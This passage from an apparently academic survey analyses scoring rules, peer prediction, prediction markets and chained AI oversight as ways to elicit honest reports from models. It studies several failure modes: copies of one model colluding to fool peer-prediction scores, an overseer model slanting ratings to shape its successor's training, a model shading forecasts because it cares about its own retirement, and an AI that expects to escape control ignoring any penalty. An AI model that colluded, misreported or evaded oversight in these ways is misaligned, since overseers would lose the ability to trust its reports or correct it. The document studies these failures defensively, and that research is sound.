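Training on pairs also differs from the theorem in that it uses only which answer scored higher, not by how much. In the example with Alice and Bob, when Alice spots a flaw, "clean" scores higher than "flaw" whenever Bob reports "clean", which is 60% of the time. Training on those comparisons would teach her to hide flaws, even though reporting them has the higher average score. The experiment shows that the scores can be a useful training signal, but the theorem does not explain why.

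### Equilibria that no scoring formula removes

Some competing equilibria remain even if the expert adapts perfectly. If Alice and Bob both report "clean" when they spot a flaw and "flaw" when they don't, their reports contain exactly as much information about each other as honest ones. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that a mechanism designed without knowledge of the prior can't always ensure that agents earn strictly more by reporting honestly than by relabelling in this way. They also design a mechanism under which agents earn strictly more in the honest equilibrium than in any other equilibrium where all agents use the same strategy. This mechanism pays each agent for agreeing with others but lowers everyone's payment when there is too little disagreement overall.

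Relabelling requires agents to coordinate on an odd convention, but they can more easily coordinate on an irrelevant feature that they all notice. Suppose Alice and Bob report "flaw" whenever a program's name has an even number of letters, as half of the names do. Their reports then always match and still vary from program to program. If the expert doesn't spot the pattern in the names, each agent earns ln 2 = 0.69 per program, again far more than they would earn by reporting honestly. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this strategy because it assumes that each participant's report depends only on its own honest answer.

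*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that the problem is general among mechanisms designed without knowledge of how the agents' observations are distributed. Such a mechanism can't distinguish the intended observation from an easier one that agents also share, such as an essay's length. If careful reading takes any effort, there is always a case in which every agent prefers the equilibrium based on the easier observation. This is a serious concern for copies of one language model, which are likely to notice the same irrelevant features and make the same mistakes.

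Their alternative is to check some reports against a trusted evaluator and pay a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose careful work costs an agent 0.1 and raises its average reward on a checked report from 0.5 to 0.9. Careful honesty is then worthwhile if the chance of a check exceeds 0.1/0.4 = 25%, whatever the other agents do. Gao and colleagues prove that, under a condition that holds for all the peer-prediction mechanisms they examined, combining checks with peer prediction needs at least as many checks as checks alone to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone. Their result assumes risk-neutral agents, and the earlier questions about independence apply to random checks too. But it suggests that a judge who can check even a modest share of answers may not need peer prediction.

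Qiu and colleagues found some sensitivity to collusion in their experiments. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants outscored honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, a participant that changed its answer alone generally scored higher by being honest, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

### Markets that settle on their own final price

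*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses the last trader's forecast to settle a prediction market, instead of the event that would normally settle it.

1. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and each make one forecast.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with some small probability.
3. The last few traders receive a fixed fee.
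4. Each earlier trader earns r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − q₀)], where q is the trader's forecast, q₀ is the one before it, and r is the final forecast.

A trader who moved the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 0.8, for example.

The last trader's forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth because that trader has seen the most evidence. If Alice's forecast is honest and later traders believe it, the final forecast will on average equal her belief, though it may be higher or lower in any one market. She might do better by exaggerating, because later traders would treat her forecast as evidence and move the final forecast toward it, and the logarithmic formula pays more for agreement on a confident forecast than on an uncertain one.

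The fixed fee removes this temptation by placing several traders with new evidence between Alice and the forecast that determines her reward. Suppose each trader has a private clue that is right 80% of the time. Under the bounds that Srinivasan and colleagues prove, six later clues are enough to make honesty Alice's strictly best strategy. It takes 21 to guarantee that she can't expect to shift the final forecast by more than one percentage point.

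The proof assumes that traders are risk-neutral and perfectly rational, that they share a prior, and that everyone knows all this. Different clues must lead to different beliefs, so that later traders can work out each clue from the forecast. The clues must also be independent given the truth, and each must carry a minimum amount of information. Most of these assumptions are also standard for ordinary markets, and Srinivasan and colleagues count only the minimum-information assumption as new.

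But some of them matter more when nobody observes the outcome. A trader who knows that everyone else is wrong can profit in an ordinary market once the outcome is known, but loses money in a self-resolving market if the others stay wrong to the end. If the 21 later traders are copies of one model with the same mistaken belief, they supply one piece of bad evidence instead of 21 independent clues, and the market rewards Alice for predicting their mistake. There is also an equilibrium in which all traders repeat the previous forecast, but each then earns zero, which is less than they would earn by being honest.

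### Honesty for every attitude to risk

Designers can relax the assumption of risk neutrality by making the honest distribution of rewards stochastically dominant. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, define a mechanism as SD-truthful if, when the other agents are honest,

Pr[S(honest) ≥ t] ≥ Pr[S(other) ≥ t]

for every reward level t and every other strategy, where S is the agent's score. Honesty is then best for any attitude to risk, including that of an agent that cares only about passing a threshold. It is still only an equilibrium, because the condition assumes that the others are honest.

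Standard mechanisms fail this test. The Peer Truth Serum rewards agents more when they agree on a rare report. With the two reviewers, it gives 1/0.2 = 5 points if both report "flaw", 1/0.8 = 1.25 if both report "clean", and nothing if they disagree. Alice earns 1.25 points on average if she is honest and 1 if she always reports "flaw". But always reporting "flaw" raises her chance of getting 5 points from 8% to 20%, so an agent that wants only the top reward will report "flaw" even when it finds none.

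Paying the agent in chances to win a prize, as the binarized scoring rule does, fixes this. If each point is worth a 20% chance of the prize, an honest agent wins 25% of the time and one that constantly raises false alarms wins 20%. This fix again relies on the agent multiplying probabilities correctly.

Replacing a total score with a single draw makes the score less informative. Zhang and colleagues measure this by sensitivity, the rate at which the average score rises with an agent's effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. If a scheme counts agreements over 100 questions, using a single draw cuts its sensitivity by a factor of ten. Drawing separately for several groups of questions and averaging the results recovers part of the loss.

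Their own mechanism, enforced agreement, removes the incentive to give the same report every time when there are only two possible reports. The judge decides in advance how many reports of each kind Alice should have, and changes some at random if she gives too many of one kind. Suppose she reviews 100 programs, the judge requires 20 reports of "flaw", and she spots flaws in 15. If she reports honestly, the judge changes five of her "clean" reports to "flaw", and she expects to agree with an honest Bob on 74.75 programs. If she reports "clean" for all 100, the judge changes 20 of them, and she expects to agree with him on only 68.75. Under simple agreement, hiding the flaws would have raised her expected total from 78.25 to 81.25.

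The proof compares the two strategies one program at a time. The final number of "flaw" reports is fixed, so hiding a flaw in one program means that the judge must mark a clean-looking program as flawed instead. The "clean" report on the flawed program has a 60% chance of matching Bob's report, compared with 85% for a program that looked clean. The "flaw" report on the clean-looking program has a 15% chance of matching, compared with 40% for the program whose flaw was hidden. Each such exchange lowers both chances of agreement, which makes the total number of matches less likely to reach any given threshold.

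This requires that Bob is more likely to spot a flaw when Alice spots one, but the probability that he does need not exceed one half. With three or more possible reports, the mechanism is no longer SD-truthful. The mechanism also doesn't remove the bad equilibria. If Bob reports every program as clean, Alice agrees with him on exactly 80 programs whatever she does, compared with about 75 on average if both are honest.

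### Agreement about rankings

A similar guarantee holds for rankings under the mechanism in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026). Agents rank a set of items, such as several answers to one question. For each pair of items, an agent gains a point for every other agent who orders them the same way and loses a point for every other agent who orders them the opposite way.

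Rewarding agreement encouraged Alice to hide flaws because "clean" was the more common report. Rankings avoid this problem if every item is equally likely to be good before anyone looks, because then no answer is expected to be more common than the others. Chen and colleagues also assume that each agent is more likely to perceive two items in their true order than in the reverse order, whatever it perceives about the other items. Several standard models of noisy ranking meet these conditions, which allow some agents to be more accurate than others.

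The proof turns a false ranking into the honest one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. A fully reversed ranking of three items, for example, takes three swaps. Each swap changes the agent's order for only one pair. If d more agents agree with the new order than disagree, the swap raises the score by 2d. A lead of d in favour of the honest order is at least as likely as the same lead against it, so the score distribution after each swap stochastically dominates the one before it.

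All the agents could still earn the maximum by listing the items alphabetically. The judge can prevent this by giving each agent the items in a random order under new labels. The agents then earn strictly more when they are all honest than under any other combination of strategies, except that they earn the same if they all reverse their rankings. Relabelling does not help if the items themselves contain a shared cue. Chen and colleagues give the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions. Answers from language models have many such cues, including their length.

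In simulations, the mechanism was the most sensitive of those tested as the number of items grew. On real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, honest-looking reports mostly earned more than random ones, but the dominance did not hold at every reward level. The main drawback is that the judge learns only an order, so if ten proofs are all wrong, an honest ranking still puts one of them first.

### Consistency and arbitrage

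With only one agent, the judge can ask related questions and look for contradictions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended work by Fluri and colleagues, who had proposed checking whether forecasts are logically consistent when nobody can yet check whether they are accurate. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to one. An event can't be more probable than another event it implies. The probability of two events both happening should equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first.

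Paleka and colleagues measure a consistency violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a logarithmic market. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite sum to 1.1 and allow a guaranteed profit of 0.01. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9, which is equally far from one, but they allow a profit of 0.057 because the same gap is a larger relative error near zero or one.

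Forecasters with fewer consistency violations were generally more accurate, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. But when Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its forecasts to remove chances for arbitrage, it improved only on the checks it was built to pass. It did no better on other checks, and its predictions were no more accurate. Consistency is therefore useful for comparing forecasters that haven't been trained for it, but it may stop being useful once a developer rewards it.

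### The betting argument

The usual argument that an agent should want to be consistent goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance to each of two candidates, exactly one of whom will win. For each candidate, it should then be willing to pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if that candidate wins. If it buys both tickets at $60, it spends $120 and gets back $100 whoever wins. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and an agent can avoid all Dutch books only if its betting prices obey the laws of probability.

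The argument assumes that an agent willing to pay $60 for each ticket will pay $120 for both. But after buying the first ticket, the agent could see that buying the second would mean paying $120 in total for a guaranteed $100, and refuse. Its stated probabilities would still be inconsistent, but the inconsistency would not lose it any money.

The same premise can make a consistent agent look inconsistent. The pessimist from the section on random checks treats a 50% chance as one third. It knows that a coin is fair, but it would pay only $33 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads, and $33 for the same ticket on tails. A judge who read these prices as probabilities would conclude that it gives heads and tails a combined chance of two thirds. Yet it would pay $100 for the pair, because one of the tickets is certain to win. If it already owned both, it would refuse $40 for either one, because selling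 would leave it with $40 and a gamble it values at $33. A trader can exploit this agent only if the agent considers each sale in isolation.

Every risk-neutral agent values a bundle of bets at the sum of their separate values. An agent with a smooth utility function does roughly the same if the stakes are small, but the pessimist undervalues each ticket by a third at any stakes. The betting argument therefore assumes much of what a designer might have hoped to derive from it. It also gives a model no reason to be consistent if nobody takes its bets.

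### Coherent answers can be false

Suppose a program has a dangerous flaw. One model gives a 99% chance that the program is safe and a 1% chance that it is unsafe, while another gives 2% and 90%. The first model passes the check perfectly, but the second fails it with a guaranteed arbitrage profit of 0.033, even though its answers are much closer to the truth. Further questions may not expose the first model, because it can answer all of them as if the program were safe.

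A consistency reward gives a model credit for agreeing with itself, which is even easier than coordinating with separate agents. A model that settles on one false story and works out its consequences carefully can score higher than an honest model that makes small errors. Asking each question in a separate conversation prevents the model from looking up its earlier answers, but it can still arrive at the same story each time.

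Some methods try to find the truth by combining consistency with what a model has already learned. Contrast-consistent search, from 2022, looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that gives each statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, while avoiding the trivial solution of 50% for everything. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, work with answers instead. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels, such as "true" or "false" for a list of claims, with the highest value of

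α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that a pretrained model gives to each label after seeing all the others, and α sets its weight. Maximising it alone would favour giving every claim the same label, which the penalty for contradictions discourages. The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, assigns the label with the highest probability under the model, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the total improves. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the total, to avoid getting stuck.

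Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones for judging truthfulness and mathematical solutions. It worked better than training on crowdsourced human labels for judging which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. The method was 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for people.

The method did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues arbitrarily defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model. Success therefore depends on the pretrained model already favoring the right answer. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account that fits this result. It treats coherence as a way to choose among labelings by their joint probability under the pretrained model, and its guarantee depends on how closely that model approximates the process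 that generated the data.

None of this gives an agent a reason to be honest. The pretrained model that supplies the probabilities is not rewarded for the labels, so it has no incentive to distort them. Rewarding a capable model for coherent labels would introduce that incentive, and the model that called the dangerous program safe would receive the full reward for consistency.

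## Outside stakes in recursive reward modelling and chains of overseers

Some oversight proposals let trained AI systems help decide another system's reward. These proposals depend on the helpers having no stake in the result.

In reward modelling, people rate a system's behaviour, a separate model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the system toward behaviour with high predicted ratings. This fails when the work is too long or too technical for people to judge. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed applying the method recursively. To train a system that writes fantasy novels, for example, people would first train simpler systems to summarise plots, check grammar and assess characters, then use their reports to help rate each novel. The novel-writing system could later help people judge work that is even harder to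 evaluate.

### The argument by induction

Call the systems A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. The case for trusting the whole chain resembles a proof by induction.

1. People can judge A₁'s work unaided, so training on their ratings makes A₁ behave as they intend.
2. If Aₖ₋₁ behaves as people intend, then people can judge Aₖ's work accurately with its help.
3. Training on accurate judgements makes Aₖ behave as people intend.
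4. Every system in the chain therefore behaves as people intend.

Leike and colleagues offer this argument conditionally, and describe their proposal as a research direction rather than a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. They don't define a game between the systems, prove an equilibrium theorem, or show that honest help is any player's best strategy.

Step 2 assumes that, at every level, judging work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues note that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it, but they expect it to hold again if the system must also explain its answer. Step 2 also assumes that the helpers' reports cover everything that matters, since Aₖ could do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. Step 3 assumes that the reward model captures people's intentions, that Aₖ finds no loopholes in it, and that training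 produces a system that does what the reward favours.

The argument also depends on errors staying bounded. Suppose each level adds an error of 1 point and passes on a fixed share of the error it inherits. If the share is one half, the total stays below 2 points however long the chain is. If each level passes on the whole error, ten levels accumulate 10 points, and if each level increases the inherited error by half, they accumulate about 113. Leike and colleagues leave open which case is realistic.

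*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a related method called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving each to a copy of a model, and combining the results. The model then learns to predict the combined answer, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. Christiano and colleagues tested this on five computational puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiment doesn't show that people can split real questions this way.

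Both methods assume something about the model's preferences. In step 2, Aₖ₋₁ will help honestly if it wants what people want, but developers see only that it earned a high reward on its own task. To infer honest help from that reward, they must assume that Aₖ₋₁ cares only about its own level's reward, so that it gains nothing by biasing the next level's. In amplification, the model's answers to easy questions help determine what its next version learns, so a model that cared about its next version would also have a reason to distort those answers.

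### A slanted evaluation

Suppose A₂ could learn to write code in either of two styles. With unlimited time, people would rate the first style 0.80 and the second only 0.75, because the second gives A₁ access to files it doesn't need. A₁ has this information. For each style, it earns 1 minus the squared difference between its rating and the one people would give, so honest ratings earn the maximum of 2 points in total. A₂ learns whichever style A₁ rates higher.

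If A₁ rates the first style 0.77 and the second 0.78, it is wrong by 0.03 each time and loses 0.0018 points, or less than 0.1% of its reward. A₂ then learns the second style. If A₁ values that result at even 0.01 points, it gains more than five times what it loses by slanting the evaluation. Small errors lose very little under a quadratic rule, but they are enough to reverse a close ranking. If people check and reward only one pair of ratings in ten, the expected loss falls to 0.00018 points.

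Developers may create such stakes themselves. Leike and colleagues suggest that training all the systems together might be practical, and that they might share parameters or be copies of one another. If a developer rewards A₁ with the sum of its own accuracy score and A₂'s rating, A₁ does best by overstating each rating by 0.5, or by as much as the scale allows if that is less. This would bias training even if A₁ had no preferences of its own.

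Keeping the rewards separate removes that incentive, but it doesn't remove a stake that A₁ already has. Even perfectly accurate ratings would leave some concerns. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* argues that an agent can still be free to pursue other aims when the verdict is correct.

### Measurements of chained oversight

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a chain of overseers would succeed. The researchers had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an adversary, and gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. They then related these ratings to the models' general ability and modelled a chain in which an overseer checks a slightly stronger system, which checks a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so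 they multiplied the steps' probabilities of success.

Adding steps makes each one easier but gives the chain more chances to fail. In one of their examples, two steps work best. The target is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability, and the game favours the overseer by 200 points when the two sides are equally able. A single step leaves the overseer 300 points behind, with a 15% chance of success. Two steps leave each overseer 50 points behind, with a 43% chance at each step and 18% overall. With three steps, each overseer is slightly ahead and succeeds 55% of the time, but all three succeed only 16% of the time.

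For a target 400 points above the first overseer, the estimated success rates with the best number of steps were low.

| Game | Overseer's aim | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| War game | Stop an AI system from escaping a company | 9.4% |

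A judge guessing at random would succeed in half the debates, so the first figure is hardly better than the others. The models date from early 2025 or before. The results depend on how fast overseers and adversaries each improve, and those rates could differ for current models.

Engels and colleagues measured how often single steps succeed and multiplied those probabilities to calculate how often a chain would. Multiplying them assumes that a system that passes its check becomes a fully trustworthy overseer, which is the induction premise again. If two steps would each succeed 90% of the time with honest overseers, the chain succeeds 81% of the time. If the second overseer passes its check but then slants its evaluation, so that the second step succeeds only half the time, the chain succeeds 45% of the time.

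Evidence about a single level of assistance is more encouraging. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which one model criticised another's work before a language-model judge assigned the training reward. The criticism reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the judge's scoring.

### Separating belief from desire

An outside stake can distort a report even if the report doesn't influence events. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts a standard example about a woman whose husband is paralysed. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and money would be worth more to her if he did, because they could enjoy it together.

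Suppose it would be worth three times as much. A bet that pays x if he recovers and y if he doesn't is then worth

0.1 × 3x + 0.9 × y = 1.2 × (0.25x + 0.75y)

to her. Multiplying every value by 1.2 doesn't change which bet is best, so she chooses exactly as someone would who gave him a 25% chance and valued money equally either way. Under a quadratic rule with small payments, she reports 25%.

If an agent's probability for an event is p, an observer can attribute any other probability p′ to the agent, provided that neither is 0 or 1, by multiplying the agent's utilities by p/p′ if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − p′) if it doesn't. The two descriptions predict the same choice among all possible bets. A scoring rule is a menu of bets, so no scoring rule can separate belief from desire if reward may be worth more in one state of the world than in another.

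A language model could have the same problem with questions about its own future. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that its developers will retire it this year, and values reward a quarter as much if they do. It will report a 20% chance. The binarized scoring rule doesn't correct for this either.

Merely wanting an event to happen is less of a problem. If the model dislikes retirement but values reward equally either way, its dislike changes the expected utility of every possible report by the same amount, so the best report stays the same. The exception is a risk-averse agent that insures itself by favouring reports that earn more reward if the unwanted event happens.

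Tsakas shows in earlier work that one extra choice can reveal the direction of the distortion. The designer needs an action that makes the event more likely, such as donating to a candidate's campaign when the forecast is about an election. After reporting a probability under the binarized scoring rule, the forecaster chooses between two coin tosses, one that gives either both the prize and the donation or neither, and one that gives either the prize alone or the donation alone. A forecaster who values the prize more if the candidate wins prefers to get the prize and the donation together, so choosing the first toss means the reported probability was too high. Choosing the second means it was too low, and indifference means it was accurate.

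The 2022 paper obtains the belief itself by asking about something in which the agent has no stake. The experimenter tells the woman that a doctor has predicted her husband's recovery, but that there is a 50% chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are worthless. Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care whether the doctor was a charlatan. An ordinary scoring rule can therefore elicit her probability that the doctor is a charlatan if her husband recovers, and her probability if he doesn't.

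Suppose her answers are 25% and 56.25%. Their average, weighted by her overall probability that her husband recovers, must equal the 50% she was told, so that probability must be 20%. The chance that the doctor is a charlatan and her husband recovers is then 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. Dividing by the 50% chance that the doctor is a charlatan gives 10%, the probability of recovery she would assign without any useful prediction.

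A developer could tell a model that a test report on its successor has a 50% chance of being random, then ask it similar questions about the report. The model would have to believe the developer, apply the laws of probability correctly, and have no stake in whether the report was random. Older methods that Tsakas reviews don't need such a proxy, but one works only if the stake consists of outside payments, which the designer must elicit first, and the others need rewards that grow without limit.

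### Forecasts that influence what they predict

These methods assume that the report doesn't change the chance of the event. But an evaluation that determines how developers train the next system changes what happens, and a public forecast can too.

Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster that reports r when the true probability is q earns 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)² on average. If the report affects q, the forecaster can raise its score by making the outcome more predictable. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of finishing on time if the forecast is 60%, and each percentage point above that encourages the team enough to raise the true chance by 0.4 points. Reporting 60% earns 0.760 on average. Reporting 80% raises the true chance to 68% and earns 0.768, so the forecaster does best by giving a figure that it knows is 12 points too high.

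Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every strictly proper rule has cases like this, even when exactly one accurate forecast exists. Under broad assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the report with the highest expected score is almost never accurate. With two outcomes, a rule can be designed to make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit, but such a rule must punish errors exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

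Accurate forecasts can be harmful too. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. Under the quadratic rule, the average score is 0.91 for a forecast of 10% or 90%, and 0.76 for 60%. A forecaster choosing among these three by score would be indifferent between the 10% forecast, which calms the public, and the 90% forecast, which very probably causes a run.

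One remedy is to train the forecaster as if its report had no influence, which resembles the myopia that market making requires. In the project example, if the forecaster starts by reporting 80%, the project finishes on time 68% of the time, so training moves the report to 68%. The true chance then falls to 63.2%, and further rounds bring the report closer to 60%. The forecaster ends up accurate without trying to steer events. If several forecasts would be accurate, however, the starting point determines which one it reaches.

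Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes restrictions whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid cases above 50%. If restrictions always prevent a wave and their absence always allows one, any forecast that gives just one probability is wrong. But the forecaster can correctly predict few cases with restrictions and many without.

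Such conditional forecasts have a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can still fail to elicit it, because the forecaster can influence which response people choose. One of their solutions is to score only an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the true probabilities. For example, if r is the forecast, q is the true probability, and x and x′ are two independent outcomes under the same forecast, then (r − x)(r − x′) equals (r − q)² on average. A forecaster penalized by this product gains nothing from making the outcome more predictable. The estimate requires more than one outcome, so the method can't be used for an event that happens only once.

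### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, removes the incentive to steer decisions by using two or more forecasters. In the basic example, a decision maker chooses between two plans for a project, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. If a single forecaster scored by the logarithmic rule is honest, the decision maker chooses the first plan and the forecaster earns −0.69 on average. If the forecaster instead claims that the first plan has only a 20% chance, the decision maker chooses the second, for which an accurate forecast earns −0.56 on average. The forecaster gains by steering toward the worse plan because its outcome is more predictable.

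Hudson's solution gives each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. If two forecasters are equally accurate, both get zero whichever plan the decision maker chooses, so neither gains from a more predictable plan. The decision maker takes the more optimistic forecast for each plan and chooses the plan that looks best. If one forecaster now says 20% for the first plan and the other honestly says 50%, the decision maker still chooses the first plan, and the dishonest forecaster loses 0.22 on average.

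Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker chooses the best plan and all forecasters describe it accurately. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can guarantee that result. The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and the scoring gives them no strict incentive to be accurate about plans that aren't chosen. In experiments with small simulated decisions, training on zero-sum scores made forecasts more accurate and decisions better, while models trained on ordinary scores learned to steer the decisions.

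The scoring removes only the stake in the decision that the score itself creates. Suppose one forecaster wants the second plan for a reason unrelated to its score. It can claim that this plan has a 51% chance of success, so that the decision maker chooses it. The false forecast lowers its score by about 0.14 points on average, so it gains by lying if it values getting the second plan at more than that. Two copies that share this preference can both say 51% and get the second plan without losing any points, because their scores cancel. Either copy could gain 0.14 points if it alone switched to an honest forecast, but copies that expect to make the same choice would not expect to gain this way.

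### Unknown preferences

The effect of an outside stake can depend on who knows about it. In *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014) study a prediction market in which the first trader also profits from a high final price. In one of their examples, the government uses a market on the severity of the next flu season to decide how much vaccine to buy, and a vaccine maker trades in that market.

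In a simplified version, the company privately knows whether the chance of a severe season is 30% or 60%, and it earns an extra 0.01 points for each percentage point in the final price. The market uses the logarithmic rule. If the company knows the chance is 30%, it would lose only 0.18 points by moving the price to 60%, and it would gain 0.30 points if traders believed the chance was 60%. Traders therefore can't trust a price of 60%. The company wouldn't move the price to 68% in this case, because it would lose slightly more than 0.30 points. If it knows the chance is 60%, it loses only 0.014 points by moving the price to 68%. A price of 68% therefore shows traders that the chance really is 60%, and the next trader moves the price back to 60%.

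The company exaggerates its forecast, but traders still learn what the company knows. Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen when the stake is certain and everyone knows about it. If traders are unsure whether the stake exists, and it is large enough, no equilibrium reveals everything the first trader knows. A developer who is unsure of an AI system's goals is in the same position as these unsure traders.

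Bergemann and colleagues model a designer who knows neither an agent's preferences nor its abilities. The agent can hide abilities but can't fake ones it lacks. It cares about its own payoff from an action plus any reward the designer adds. The model therefore includes an outside stake, which the designer tries to offset.

One result uses a form of peer prediction to control what several agents do as well as what they report. In the example, two agents each receive a good or a bad signal. Half the time both signals are good, and otherwise exactly one is. People want both agents to approve a project if both signals are good and reject it otherwise, but each agent gains 1 point from approving. The designer asks the agents for their signals, tells them what to do, and combines three incentives.

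- A quadratic score rewards each agent according to how well its reported signal predicts the other's. An agent with a good signal expects 5/9 for reporting it and 1/3 for lying. An agent with a bad signal expects 1 and 7/9.
- A charge of 1 point for approving cancels the agent's own gain from it.
- An infinite penalty applies to any action other than the one the designer asked for.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can use this method to get agents to carry out any feasible plan, as long as agents with different preferences, abilities or information also have different beliefs about each other. The more similar those beliefs are, the larger the reward has to be. Suppose one kind of agent gives a 60% chance that the other agent is of a certain kind, another gives a 62% chance, and either could gain up to 1 point by lying about its own kind. The designer then has to multiply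 the score by 1,250. The designer also needs to know what each kind of agent believes.

### A weak monitor that sets the reward

Bergemann and colleagues also model a weak monitor that oversees a stronger agent, which is close to a single step of recursive reward modelling. The agent sees a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and chooses an action. People want the action to equal the number. The agent and the monitor each want it to exceed the number, but by different amounts, called their biases. The monitor can see the agent's bias but not the number.

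People can let the monitor approve the agent or impose a default action of 0.5, let it limit which actions the agent may take, or let it choose the agent's reward. The table shows people's average squared error if the monitor's bias is 0.1.

| Monitor's power | Agent's bias is 0 | Agent's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or impose the default | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit the permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
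| Choose the reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets the reward always gives the agent the monitor's own bias. This helps if the agent was more biased than the monitor, but it adds bias to an agent that already wanted what people want. If the agent's bias is 0.3 with some probability and otherwise 0, approval is best when that probability is below about 9%, limits on actions between 9% and 12%, and control of the reward above 12%.

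People can do better by restricting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the agent might have. Each schedule cancels its matching bias and also rewards two absurd actions, such as 1.8 and −0.8, which the agent would choose only if the monitor picked the wrong schedule. Suppose the agent's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1. If the monitor honestly picks the schedule for 0.3, its average squared error, measured against the action it prefers, is 0.010. If it picks the schedule for 0.2 instead, the agent takes the monitor's preferred action 90% of the time but chooses 1.8 the rest of the time, which raises the monitor's average error to 0.056. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if the monitor's bias is within a known limit, such a menu makes honesty its only best choice and the agent's action exactly right.

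This result relies on reward adding to the agent's own payoff at a known rate. Suppose an agent with a bias of 0.3 values reward 10% more than the designer assumed. Even if the monitor is honest, the agent takes one of the absurd actions about 8% of the time. People's average squared error rises from 0 to about 0.055, compared with 0.010 if they had let the monitor set the reward.

The strongest results also assume that the designer can increase rewards without limit and without giving up anything of value. This may be true of a number in a training algorithm, but it is not true of money, computing time or a promise of continued operation. An agent that gains 5 points from approving a project will approve it if the largest possible penalty is worth only 1 point to it. Bergemann and colleagues call their peer-scoring result a benchmark, and it shows how much a designer could achieve with unlimited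 reward.

Larger rewards don't help if how much an agent values reward depends on what it does. If an agent expects to escape its developers' control by taking a forbidden action, and would not care about reward afterwards, it puts zero weight on the penalty for that action. Making the penalty a thousand times larger therefore gives it no more reason to obey.

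## What training optimises in place of expected reward

Under the selection reading of a guarantee, the premises describe the training algorithm rather than the model's preferences, so anyone can check them by working out which outputs the algorithm makes more likely.

### The plain policy gradient follows the average

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a policy gradient. Suppose a model gives output y with probability π(y), and a sampled output earns reward R. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters by

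η(R − b) ∇log π(y),

where η is a small step size, ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely, and b is a baseline such as the recent average reward. Outputs that beat the baseline become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

The average change weights each output by its probability. Since π(y)∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y), and the baseline term cancels because probabilities always add up to one, the average change is

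η Σ ∇π(y) E[R | y],

which is η times the gradient of the average reward. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on training models to reason, states the aim in the same way: estimate the gradient of expected reward and take a step along it.

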